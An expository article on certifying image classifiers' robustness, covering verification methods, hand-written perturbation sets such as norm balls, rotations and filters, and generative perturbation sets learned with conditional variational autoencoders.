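# Certifying neural networks against real-world distribution shifts with learned generative perturbation models

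## What a robustness certificate says and how a verifier produces one

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. Researchers usually define the set by hand as every image whose pixels differ from those of one photograph by no more than some small amount. Fog, snow and changing light are hard to describe that way, so some researchers train a generative model, a network that produces images, on examples of the change and use its outputs as the set. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) attached such a model to an image classifier and verified the two together. Both kinds of certificate rely on the same verification methods, which are easiest to explain with the hand-defined set.

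### Classifiers and specifications

The classifiers in question are feed-forward networks, stacks of layers in which each layer reads the output of the one before. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function ρ to each of the resulting numbers:

h₁ = ρ(W₁x + b₁),  h₂ = ρ(W₂h₁ + b₂),  and so on.

The most popular activation is the ReLU, ρ(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer outputs one score per label, f₁(x), …, fₖ(x), and the predicted label is the one with the largest score, C(x) = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x). Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function that computes its outputs from the input by arithmetic.

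The function can still be hard to read from the weights. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives two small networks of the same shape, each with three hidden ReLUs. The first, whose weights are all 0, 1 or −1, computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 9) to 9.026. It seems to compute roughly the same function, but it is hard to tell from the weights how large its error can get.

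Proving anything about a network requires a mathematical statement of what it should do. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig notes that the network would probably be unnecessary if someone could. Weaker requirements can be written as specifications of the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls A the precondition and B the postcondition. One much-studied example is a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by picking the action with the lowest score. One specification for it requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast.

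For image classifiers the standard specification is robustness in a norm ball:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  C(x) = y₀

Here x₀ is a particular image, y₀ is its correct label, and ‖x − x₀‖ is a distance between images. A common distance is the largest change in any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 then allows every image in which each pixel's brightness differs from its value in x₀ by at most 0.1. These images make up the norm ball around x₀.

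### Proof, test accuracy and failed attacks

A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies A while the network's output violates B. The certificate is a proof that no counterexample exists.

For a classifier, the verifier searches the whole set for the smallest margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to add layers to the end of a network so that it outputs such a number directly. If the smallest margin is positive, the specification holds. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

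Test accuracy, by contrast, counts correct answers on a finite list of images, and no list could cover a norm ball. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard small dataset, has 784 pixels. If every pixel could take only two values, one image would already have 2⁷⁸⁴ variants, a 237-digit number.

A failed attack is also much weaker evidence than a certificate. An attack is a program that searches for a counterexample, typically by changing an image in small steps to push the network towards a wrong answer. If it finds none, the network may be robust or the attack may be poor. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and insist that a verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist.

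A certificate covers only x₀ and its neighbours, so researchers run the verifier on many test images and report the share that it certifies. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) used a program called ReluVal to certify 39.4% of 5,000 randomly selected MNIST images for changes of up to 5 per pixel on the paper's scale. The lack of a certificate for the remaining images does not mean that each had a counterexample.

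### Pushing a whole set through the layers

Verifiers fall into two broad families. One pushes the entire input set through the network at once; the other breaks the problem into cases.

The method that takes the least computation to pass a set of inputs through a network replaces each input and neuron value with a range, and it needs only two rules. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible result uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, and the highest possible result uses the opposite ends. For an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, the verifier applies the function to both ends of the range.

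Bunel and colleagues supply a network small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden ReLUs:

p = x₁ + x₂,  q = −x₁ − x₂

a = max(p, 0),  b = max(q, 0)

v = −a − b

The task is to prove that the output v is always above −5. Both p and q range over [−4, 4], so a and b each range over [0, 4], and v ranges over [−8, 0]. Since −8 is below −5, these intervals don't prove the required bound.

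Yet the requirement holds. Because q is always −p, at most one of the two ReLUs can be positive, so v equals −|x₁ + x₂| and is never below −4. For v to reach −8, a and b would both have to be 4, but a = 4 only when both inputs are 2, and b = 4 only when both are −2. Interval arithmetic treats p and q as independent, so it includes a combination that no input produces.

The ranges are an example of an abstraction, a simpler description of the network that allows everything the network can do, and possibly more. If the requirement holds for the abstraction, it also holds for the network. If it fails for the abstraction, the violation may be real, or it may be a spurious counterexample that the network cannot produce, such as a = b = 4. A verifier that uses only intervals has to return "unknown" here. It would also return "unknown" for the requirement v > −3, which is false because x₁ = x₂ =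 2 gives v = −4.

Linear bounds do better because they preserve some of the connection between neurons. Suppose a ReLU's input t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output then never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

max(t, 0) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

With l = −4 and u = 4, this gives a ≤ (p + 4)/2 and b ≤ (q + 4)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels p and q and leaves a + b ≤ 4. So v ≥ −4, which proves the requirement.

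In larger networks, the verifier usually works backwards from the output. As *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes it, the verifier substitutes linear bounds for one layer after another until only the network's inputs remain, then computes the worst case over the input set. The numbers l and u for each hidden neuron come from applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. The answer happened to be exact in the toy network, but in a deep network each straight line can add some slack, which can accumulate until the verifier again returns "unknown".

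### Splitting into cases

The other family uses the fact that a ReLU has only two phases, off, with output zero, and on, with output equal to input. In the toy network, we can split on p. If p ≥ 0, then a = p and b = 0, so v = −p, which is at least −4. If p ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −p, so v = p, which is also at least −4. Both cases pass, and together they cover every input.

The same approach works on any ReLU network. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the exact minimum. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ phase combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on the worst instances.

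Verifiers usually avoid checking every case by using branch and bound. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole input set. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each half, drops any half whose bound is positive, and splits the others again. It stops when no parts are left, which completes the proof, or when it finds an input with a negative margin.

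A verifier can also split the input range instead of splitting on a ReLU. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes an intruder's distance, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach, between 1 and 5, and must output a steering angle of at most 20. Its two hidden neurons compute 2·distance + 3·angle and distance + angle, and the output is their difference. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the output by [0, 22], which is too loose to prove the limit. Splitting the angle's range at 3 and bounding each half separately gives [2, 16] and [6, 20], both within the limit. Tracking the formulas instead of the numbers simplifies the output to distance + 2·angle, which gives [6, 16] without a split. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because its efficiency drops sharply as the number of inputs grows, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*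 (2018). An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

Experiments by Bunel and colleagues show how much the quality of the bounds matters. They ran several verifiers on 188 requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs. Reluplex, an earlier program that splits on ReLU phases, settled 79.26% of them within two hours each. The best branch-and-bound variant settled 98.40% within one hour each. It took about six times as long as Reluplex on each case (1.81 seconds against 0.30), but its tighter bounds left it far fewer cases to examine.

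In practice, the two families have merged. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false requirement, and complete if it settles every query, given enough time. Interval propagation alone is sound because its ranges include every value the network can produce, but it is incomplete, as the toy network shows. Phase splitting on a ReLU network is both sound and complete because there are finitely many cases and linear programming settles each one. Curved activations such as the sigmoid can't be split into finitely many linear pieces, a difficulty that comes up again with image generators.

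Of the two properties, soundness is the essential one for users. The competition's scoring reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, which is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

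Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Albarghouthi points to work showing that a network with a proof over the reals may still fail when run in that arithmetic. Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the stated set, which in effect enlarged the set and could make a true requirement false. In 2026 the organisers began requiring the input to satisfy the specification exactly, but the result in cases very close to the boundary can still depend on details of the software.

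### Distribution shifts and generative models

None of this machinery depends on the input set being a norm ball. Write S(x₀) for the perturbation set, the inputs that count as changed versions of x₀ and should get the same answer, and the specification becomes

x ∈ S(x₀)  ⇒  C(x) = y₀

The hard part is choosing an S(x₀) that matches the inputs the network will receive in use. A distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the network's training data. For example, a street-sign classifier might be trained on photographs taken in clear weather and then used in snow. Wu and colleagues observe that a simple formula for "the same sign with varying amounts of snow" would be very hard to find, and a norm ball is a poor substitute.

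A generative model, a network that learns from examples to produce new data resembling them, can supply the set instead. To make an image, one draws a list of numbers z, called a code, at random from a simple distribution such as a bell curve and runs the network on it. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) describe this procedure in *VeriFlow* for one type of generator, the flow model. The space of all codes is called the latent space. In a flow model the code is as long as the image, but many other generators use a much shorter one. For distribution shifts the generator G(x, z) also reads the clean image x, such as a street sign, and z determines how the snow changes it. Wu and colleagues ran a trained generator on a regular grid of codes and obtained foggy and brightened versions of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Codes near the centre of the latent space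 represent more typical changes than codes far from it, so a limit on the size of z can serve the same purpose as ε in a norm ball.

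## Why hand-written perturbation sets miss deployment conditions

### What a norm ball contains

Suppose stronger light brightens all 28 × 28 = 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.2. The maximum norm of this change, which is the largest change in any single pixel, is 0.2. Its Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is √(784 × 0.2²) = 5.6.

A maximum-norm ball needs a radius of 0.2 to include the brighter image. If we ignore pixels already close to black or white, it also includes every image in which each pixel goes up or down by 0.2 independently of its neighbours. All the pixels change in the same direction in only two of these 2⁷⁸⁴ patterns. Almost all the rest look like static, which no camera produces when the light changes.

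The Euclidean ball of radius 5.6 has a different problem. It includes images in which 31 pixels flip from black to white, because √31 is about 5.57. Those pixels are enough to draw a bar ten pixels long and three thick, which could turn a 1 into a 7.

Maximum-norm balls are especially poorly suited to movement. If an image is black on the left and white on the right, with a sharp vertical edge between them, shifting it by one pixel changes the pixels in one column by 1, the largest change possible. A ball around the original that includes the shifted image therefore includes every possible image. Certification already fails at a radius of 0.5, where every ball includes the uniform grey image, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from grey. A classifier gives the grey image only one label, so it can't be robust at that radius around both a 3 and an 8.

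Two papers criticize norms more broadly as measures of visual similarity. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly see a slight rotation, even though it changes the image by a large distance in norm. Removing a few important edges can change what people see, even though the distance is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

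### Missing changes and impossible inputs

A hand-written perturbation set can omit changes that occur in deployment, in which case the certificate is valid but doesn't cover them. It can also include inputs that never occur, and a proof may then fail because of them. For example, a classifier that classifies a sign correctly in every kind of fog still gets no certificate if it misclassifies one unrealistic pattern of static in the set.

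Increasing the radius of a norm ball takes in more real changes but also far more impossible inputs. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) sketch the space of images with small changes of brightness and hue inside the ball, rotations and new camera angles outside it, and snow and lens flare further out. They note that a large enough ball might contain the images from a moved camera, but that the resulting bounds would be too loose to prove anything.

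The choice of perturbation set can also change how robust a network appears. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) found a classifier highly sensitive to noise but slightly less vulnerable to changes in brightness and contrast, a difference that testing noise alone would have missed. The paper calls the lower vulnerability reassuring because outdoor conditions that affect brightness and contrast are hard to predict.

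Ladner and colleagues still illustrate a problem in the 2026 competition with an MNIST classifier, one input image and a threshold ε.

### Semantify-NN: the change as extra layers

A more faithful set describes a change by its own parameters, such as rotation angle or brightness. If g(x, θ) is the image x after a change with parameters θ, then S(x) consists of g(x, θ) for every θ in a stated range. A norm ball is the special case with one free parameter for each pixel.

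Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write g as a few neural network layers and attach them to the front of the classifier. Their tool, Semantify-NN, then gives the combined network to an ordinary verifier. For brightness b and contrast c, a pixel with value x becomes (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Two ReLUs do the cutting:

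new value = ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1)

With c = 0 and b = 0.2, a pixel at 0.9 becomes ReLU(1.1) − ReLU(0.1) = 1, as it should. Since x is fixed, the combined network's only inputs are b and c, so the verifier searches a two-dimensional set instead of a 784-dimensional one. Every point in the two-dimensional set corresponds to an image that the formula can produce.

The gain is large for hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel. As a baseline, Mohapatra and colleagues computed the lowest and highest value each pixel could take and had the verifier treat the pixels as independent. For one CIFAR-10 network, this certified an average hue shift of about 0.2 degrees. Adding the hue layer raised that to 21 degrees, and splitting the range into smaller parts raised it to 58. A grid search found errors at 87 degrees on average, so the certified figure was within a factor of two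 of the true limit.

Rotation is harder because each pixel of the rotated image is a blend of original pixels. Each original pixel's share of the blend is zero at most angles but rises as high as 1 within a narrow range, so linear bounds on it are loose. Without splitting the range of angles, the tool certified the same kind of CIFAR-10 network for 0.006 degrees. Simple splitting would have needed around 40,000 parts. Mohapatra and colleagues instead divided the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 pieces that shared one set of linear bounds. This raised the average to 14.8 degrees, compared with 37.5 for the grid search.

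A verifier based on linear bounds can't certify a wide range of rotations in one pass, because it would also have to certify every weighted average of the rotated images. For example, an equal blend of an upright stroke and the same stroke turned by 90 degrees is a cross, which is not a rotated stroke. So even when a formula describes the rotations exactly, the verifier's approximation of it can include images that no rotation produces.

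An image has only finitely many shifts by a whole number of pixels, so Mohapatra and colleagues could check them all by running the network on each one. This doesn't work for rotations because angles are continuous, so correct answers at 30 and 30.00009 degrees don't guarantee correct answers at the angles in between.

### DeepG: two bounds for each pixel

Bounding a rotation one operation at a time loosens the bounds at every step. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) avoid this by treating the whole transformation as a single function. Their system, DeepG, computes linear lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value in terms of the transformation's parameters. It then passes these bounds to a verifier as the set of inputs to check.

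Their worked example follows one pixel of an MNIST digit as the image turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians, or 45 degrees. DeepG finds the lower bound in three steps:

1. It samples five angles, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, at which the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming gives the line 1.07 − 0.9φ, which fits closely beneath these points but may rise above the true curve between them.
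2. It bounds how far the line can rise above the curve anywhere in the range. A limit on how fast the pixel's value can change with the angle makes this possible, because a few samples then constrain everything between them. Here the result is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.1. The new line, 0.97 − 0.9φ, lies below the curve at every angle.

The sampling in the first step therefore does not weaken the proof. Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval arithmetic on networks that they had trained to resist the change in question, using up to 100 test images for each dataset:

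| Dataset and change | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), scaling up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 28.4% | 87.8% |

The certification rate depended as much on how the network was trained as on the bounds. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, DeepG certified only 12% of images for the two-pixel shift. Much of the shortfall came from the network itself, since randomly chosen shifts caused it to misclassify 52% of images.

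Certification becomes less precise when several changes are combined. DeepG certified 34% of MNIST digits under scaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5 degrees, and small changes in brightness and contrast, although random attacks fooled the network on none of the images. A gap this wide suggests that loose bounds caused many of the certification failures, though failed attacks don't prove that the network is robust.

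Later work has mostly made the method faster or tighter. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to use during training and applied it to a driving network. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight bound with several connected pieces. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) want to verify runway detectors for landing aircraft. In *Certified geometric robustness*, they replaced DeepG's slow iterative steps with formulas that GPUs can evaluate in parallel, for a speedup of up to 526 times.

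### VeriS: filters and time-warps

Blur and echo also change many values together. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, presented at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026, introduces VeriS, a tool that encodes such changes as a small subnetwork. If P∗x is the result of applying a fixed filter P to the input x, the subnetwork computes

x + z(P∗x − x),  0 ≤ z ≤ 1

The variable z sets the filter's strength, from 0 (input unchanged) to 1 (filter fully applied). For the signal x = (1, 2, 3, 4), the paper's echo filter gives (1, 2.5, 4, 3) at full strength, so z = 0.5 gives (1, 2.25, 3.5, 3.5). All four values depend on z, so they can't vary separately. The subnetwork is one linear layer, and the verifier has to search only over z.

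VeriS also handles time-warping, which stretches some parts of a recording and compresses others. The formula contains absolute values, which verifiers bound poorly, so VeriS rewrites |t| as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) and merges neighbouring linear operations. These steps raised the number of time-warping problems the verifiers solved from 0 to 947, out of 1,944.

VeriS settled 4,289 (78%) of 5,508 problems in speech, heart monitoring and image recognition. It proved robustness in 3,529, or 64% of all the problems, and found a counterexample in the other 760. The paper's abstract describes both groups as successfully verified.

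The filter experiments also show how much impossible inputs hinder verification. On 3,564 filtering problems, the paper compared VeriS with a method that gives every input value its own independent range. With independent ranges, the verifier proved none of the problems and found counterexamples for all but 18. The paper treats these counterexamples as spurious because they break the constraints that the filter imposes. VeriS proved 2,582 of the same problems. The comparison probably favors VeriS, since the paper acknowledges that tighter ranges might exist, but tighter ranges seem unlikely to account for such a large gap.

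VeriS covers only the straight path from the original input to one filtered version, so a certificate for horizontal motion blur does not extend to blur at another angle. Letting each number in the filter vary would cover more cases but, according to the paper, could bring back spurious counterexamples.

### Changes without a usable formula

All three tools start from a hand-written formula. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that some changes, such as making a lying dog stand up, have no explicit mathematical expression. A photograph of the lying dog doesn't show its legs and belly from the front, so no rule for moving pixels can supply them.

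Lighting is difficult for the same reason. Adding 0.2 to every pixel imitates a longer exposure, but not a change in the sun's position, which brightens one side of a post, darkens the other and moves its shadow. Computing the new image would require the shape and material of everything in view. Snow would require the position and size of every flake, and what the settled snow hides. A detailed simulation could supply some of this information, but someone would first have to build a three-dimensional model of each scene.

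Camera movement is a partial exception. Durand and colleagues derive an exact formula for how the image of a flat surface changes as the camera moves or turns, and they adapt DeepG's approach to bound the pixel values. This works for traffic signs, road markings and runways if the lens properties are known and nothing blocks the view. It doesn't work for a street full of parked cars, because moving the camera sideways reveals surfaces hidden in the original photograph.

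In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) propose learning the perturbation set from pairs of clean and changed images when the changes are hard to specify by hand.

### The case for writing the set by hand

One advantage of hand-written sets over learned ones, as Wong and Kolter point out, is that a mathematically defined set has no approximation error. If the requirement is "every rotation of this image by up to 10 degrees", the set contains all of them by definition. A learned set might miss some, and someone has to measure how many.

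A formula is also easy to audit. An aviation regulator can read "up to 10 degrees", ask why the limit isn't 15, and check the code that rotates the image, but can't read a generator's weights in the same way. Formulas need no training data, which matters when the conditions are rare or dangerous to photograph.

An angle such as "10 degrees" does not define a rotation perturbation exactly. A rotated pixel grid doesn't line up with the original one, so the software has to blend neighbouring pixels, and Semantify-NN and DeepG use different blending rules. Their certificates for the same angle therefore cover slightly different images, but readers can see the difference in the formulas and judge whether it matters.

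The norm ball is easiest to justify when the threat is a deliberate attacker. Wu and colleagues, who built their method for weather and lighting, accept that norm balls are useful against malicious threats. An attacker who can alter every pixel by up to 0.1 has no reason to keep the image realistic and will choose whichever pattern of static fools the network. The certificate therefore needs to cover these unrealistic images, even though including them makes the norm ball a poor model of weather.

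## Learning a perturbation set from pairs of clean and changed images

A change in a room's lighting from noon to lamplight can be photographed but not written as a formula. Wong and Kolter therefore start from pairs (x, x̃), where x is a clean image and x̃ is a changed version of the same scene. A generative model learns from many pairs how the changed versions differ from the clean ones. Bounding the model's code then defines a perturbation set, which contains the images the model can generate from x within that bound.

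### Building the set

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE, which consists of three networks:

1. The encoder reads both images of a pair and outputs a mean μ(x, x̃) and a standard deviation σ(x, x̃) for each number in the code. Together they describe a bell curve over the codes that could account for the change.
2. The prior network reads only the clean image and outputs its own mean μ(x) and deviation σ(x). Its bell curve covers the changes that are plausible for x when x̃ is unknown.
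3. The decoder reads the clean image and a code c, and outputs a changed image, Dec(x, c).

During training, the encoder supplies a code for each pair, and the training program adjusts all three networks so that the decoder's output comes close to x̃. A new image arrives without a changed partner, so the encoder can't supply a code for it. Wong and Kolter therefore keep only the prior network and the decoder, and combine them into a generator:

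G(x, z) = Dec(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·z)

The code z = 0 gives the prior network's mean, and z = 1 in some position moves that number of the code up by one standard deviation. The perturbation set contains every image that the generator produces from a code within the latent radius δ:

S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here ‖z‖ is the Euclidean norm. The generator does the shifting and scaling, so the codes for every image fill the same ball around zero. A program that can search a norm ball of pixels can therefore search this one too.

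Wu and colleagues note that, because of this scaling, a given δ allows different amounts of change for different images and different generators. If the code is a single number and δ = 3, the decoder receives codes from 0.5 to 3.5 for an image with μ(x) = 2 and σ(x) = 0.5, but only from 1.7 to 2.3 for an image with the same mean and σ(x) = 0.1. A classifier certified at δ = 3 with one generator therefore isn't necessarily more robust than one certified at δ = 2 with another.

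Wong and Kolter used a code of only 256 numbers for photographs of 125 × 187 pixels, which contain about 70,000 colour values. Their variational autoencoder avoids the blurry pictures such models have a reputation for because its decoder also receives the clean image, so it has to learn only the change, not how to generate the whole image.

### The training objective

For each pair, training maximizes

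E[log p(x̃ | x, c)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the encoder's bell curve, p is the prior network's, and E is the average over codes c drawn from q. The expression is a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the changed image, given the clean one.

The part before the minus sign rewards accurate reconstruction. Wong and Kolter model each pixel value of x̃ as a bell curve with variance 1, centred on the decoder's output. If the image has m values, this gives

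log p(x̃ | x, c) = −½‖x̃ − Dec(x, c)‖² − ½ m log 2π

The last term is constant, so maximizing the expression is equivalent to minimizing the squared difference between the real changed image and the decoder's output.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one number of the code, let d be the distance between the two means and s the encoder's deviation, both measured in units of the prior network's deviation. The divergence is then

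½(s² + d² − 1 − log s²)

For each latent number, the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior network's is zero when the two distributions coincide. It is 2 if their means are two standard deviations apart and their widths are equal, and about 1.8 if their means coincide but the encoder's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior network's.

Without the KL penalty, the encoder could map each changed image to its own distant region of the latent space. Reconstruction would be excellent, but a ball of moderate size around the prior network's mean would miss the codes that produce the real changes. Too heavy a penalty pushes the encoder toward codes that carry no information about the change, such as whether it was fog or snow. Wong and Kolter set this balance with a weight on the penalty. On CIFAR-10 they never raised it above 0.01, which favours reconstruction. For the lighting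 photographs they used 1, and 10 at the highest resolution, to keep the generated images looking reasonable.

### Two properties of a good set

A generator learned from data could miss real changes or add false ones, so Wong and Kolter define two properties to test for.

The necessary subset property requires S(x) to contain a close match for the real changed image. It holds at approximation error e if some member x′ of S(x) lies within distance e of x̃. Measuring the error means solving

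minimize ‖G(x, z) − x̃‖² over all codes with ‖z‖ ≤ δ

by gradient descent, which changes the code in small steps that bring the output closer to x̃. In a tutorial on the method, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a small CVAE on one CIFAR-10 picture of a frog and twelve corrupted versions of it. Starting from random codes, the search reduces the mean squared error per pixel value from 0.0165 to 0.0017 in 50 steps. The search can miss the best code, so the result is an upper limit on the approximation error.

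The set of all possible images would pass this test with zero error, but it is useless as a perturbation set. The sufficient likelihood property is meant to exclude it. For each code drawn at random from a standard normal distribution cut off at radius δ, the model gives x̃ a probability density. The property requires the average density over many draws to exceed a threshold. In practice, Wong and Kolter report the expected approximation error, which is the average squared distance from x̃ to a randomly drawn member of the set. For the frog it is 0.017, ten times the error of the best match.

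The sufficient likelihood property concerns an average, so it only loosely limits unrealistic changes. A perturbation set can satisfy it even if a few codes produce images that no real change would produce. Random sampling would rarely select those codes, but a verifier has to account for all of them.

### What the theorems prove

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained CVAE has both properties. Both theorems concern a single pair (x, x̃) and assume that, on that pair, the reconstruction term is at least some number R and the KL term for the i-th number of the code is at most Kᵢ/2.

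Choose a share α between 0 and 1. If the code has k numbers, let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of the probability of a k-dimensional standard bell curve. Theorem 1 guarantees a code z that satisfies both

‖z‖ ≤ B·r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

and

‖G(x, z) − x̃‖² ≤ −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α)

B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ. It equals 1 when they are all zero and is larger otherwise.

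The error bound is simpler than it looks. Take R to be the score that the CVAE actually reached. By the formula for log p, this is minus half the average squared reconstruction error, minus ½ m log 2π. Substituting it cancels the constant and leaves

‖G(x, z) − x̃‖² ≤ (average squared reconstruction error) / (1 − α)

Dividing both sides by m gives the same statement for the mean squared error per pixel value.

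A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 values, and the CVAE's reconstruction error on test images averaged 0.000573 per value, or 1.76 per image. For a pair with that error, m log 2π is 5,645.96 and R is −2,823.86, so −(2R + m log 2π) = 5,647.72 − 5,645.96 = 1.76, which matches the error per image. With α = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that some code produces an output within 1.76/0.95 = 1.85 of the real corrupted image in squared distance, or 0.0006 per value.

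The proof uses the average squared reconstruction error over codes drawn from the encoder's bell curve, which is known. The ball of radius r contains a fraction 1 − α of these codes, so at least one code in the ball has an error no larger than the average divided by 1 − α. For example, if the average error is 10 and the ball contains 95% of the codes, at least one code in the ball has an error of at most 10/0.95 ≈ 10.5. If every code in the ball had a larger error, those codes alone would push the average above 10.

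That ball is centred on the encoder's mean, whereas S(x) is centred on the prior network's mean. Converting the encoder's units into the prior network's stretches the ball by a factor of at most B, and the KL assumption puts the two means within √(K₁ + … + Kₖ) of each other. Adding the stretched ball's radius to the distance between the means gives the bound on ‖z‖.

This bound can be larger than the radius used in practice. The CIFAR-10 decoder takes a 500-dimensional code, and the ball that holds 95% of the probability in that space has a radius of about 23.5. The KL term averaged 69.3 on test images, which makes the square root in the bound about 11.8. Since B is at least 1, the theorem requires a latent radius of at least 35 for a typical pair, but Wong and Kolter used 28. A larger α barely lowers this requirement, because even the ball holding only 5% of the probability has a radius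 of about 21. The guaranteed error of 0.0006 therefore doesn't apply to the set they built, where they measured an error of 0.005.

Theorem 2 covers the average over the set instead of the best match. If z is drawn from a standard bell curve cut off at radius r, the average squared distance between G(x, z) and x̃ is at most the bound from Theorem 1 multiplied by a factor H. H is a product with one term for each number in the code, and it grows exponentially with the Kᵢ. If each of 500 terms were 1.1, H would be about 5 × 10²⁰. Better training improves the bound, but for realistic values the bound is far too loose to use.

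Wong and Kolter consider some gap between the two bounds desirable. A set that covers twelve corruptions has to contain images far from any one of them, so a random member shouldn't be close to x̃.

### What the theorems leave out

As reconstruction becomes perfect and KL divergence falls to zero, Theorem 1's approximation error shrinks to zero and its radius shrinks to r. Wong and Kolter warn in a footnote that these limits may be unattainable in practice, because variational autoencoders generally leave a gap that training doesn't close. The two limits also conflict when the same image has several changed versions. Zero KL divergence means that the encoder's codes for the foggy frog and the snowy frog follow the same distribution, so the decoder can't reproduce both pictures from them.

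The theorems also don't guarantee success on new images. Their assumption concerns the loss on a single pair, and a small average loss doesn't rule out a large loss on some pairs. Wu and colleagues nevertheless summarize the theorems as covering any pair from the real shift, provided the loss over the whole population is small. One can measure the loss on held-out pairs and apply the theorem, but the images a network processes in use usually have no clean partner to measure against.

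The learned perturbation set is also not guaranteed to include kinds of change that are missing from the training pairs. A CVAE trained on fog and snow may or may not produce something like sleet, and its training objective does not reward it for doing so.

Theorem 1 puts no limit on what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function that is zero except for a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². The area under the spike is 1/a, so as a grows, the average error tends to zero while the maximum tends to infinity. A CVAE can similarly have a low average loss and still produce a very wrong image from some code nearby. On CIFAR-10, a gradient search for the member of the set furthest from x̃ found one with a mean squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.029 for a random member. Some of that distance is legitimate, since a snowy frog differs greatly from a blurred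 one, but one can't tell real variety from false images by the error alone.

### Three trained generators

Wong and Kolter tested the method on three kinds of change. The errors in the table are mean squared differences, averaged over test images.

| Setting | Latent radius δ | Approximation error | Expected approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation, translation and skew | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
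| CIFAR-10: twelve corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Photographs of indoor scenes: lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The errors aren't comparable between datasets, because misplacing a white stroke on a black background by one pixel produces a large squared error, while getting the brightness of a smooth wall slightly wrong produces almost none. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a squared error of 0.005 means a typical value is off by about 0.07.

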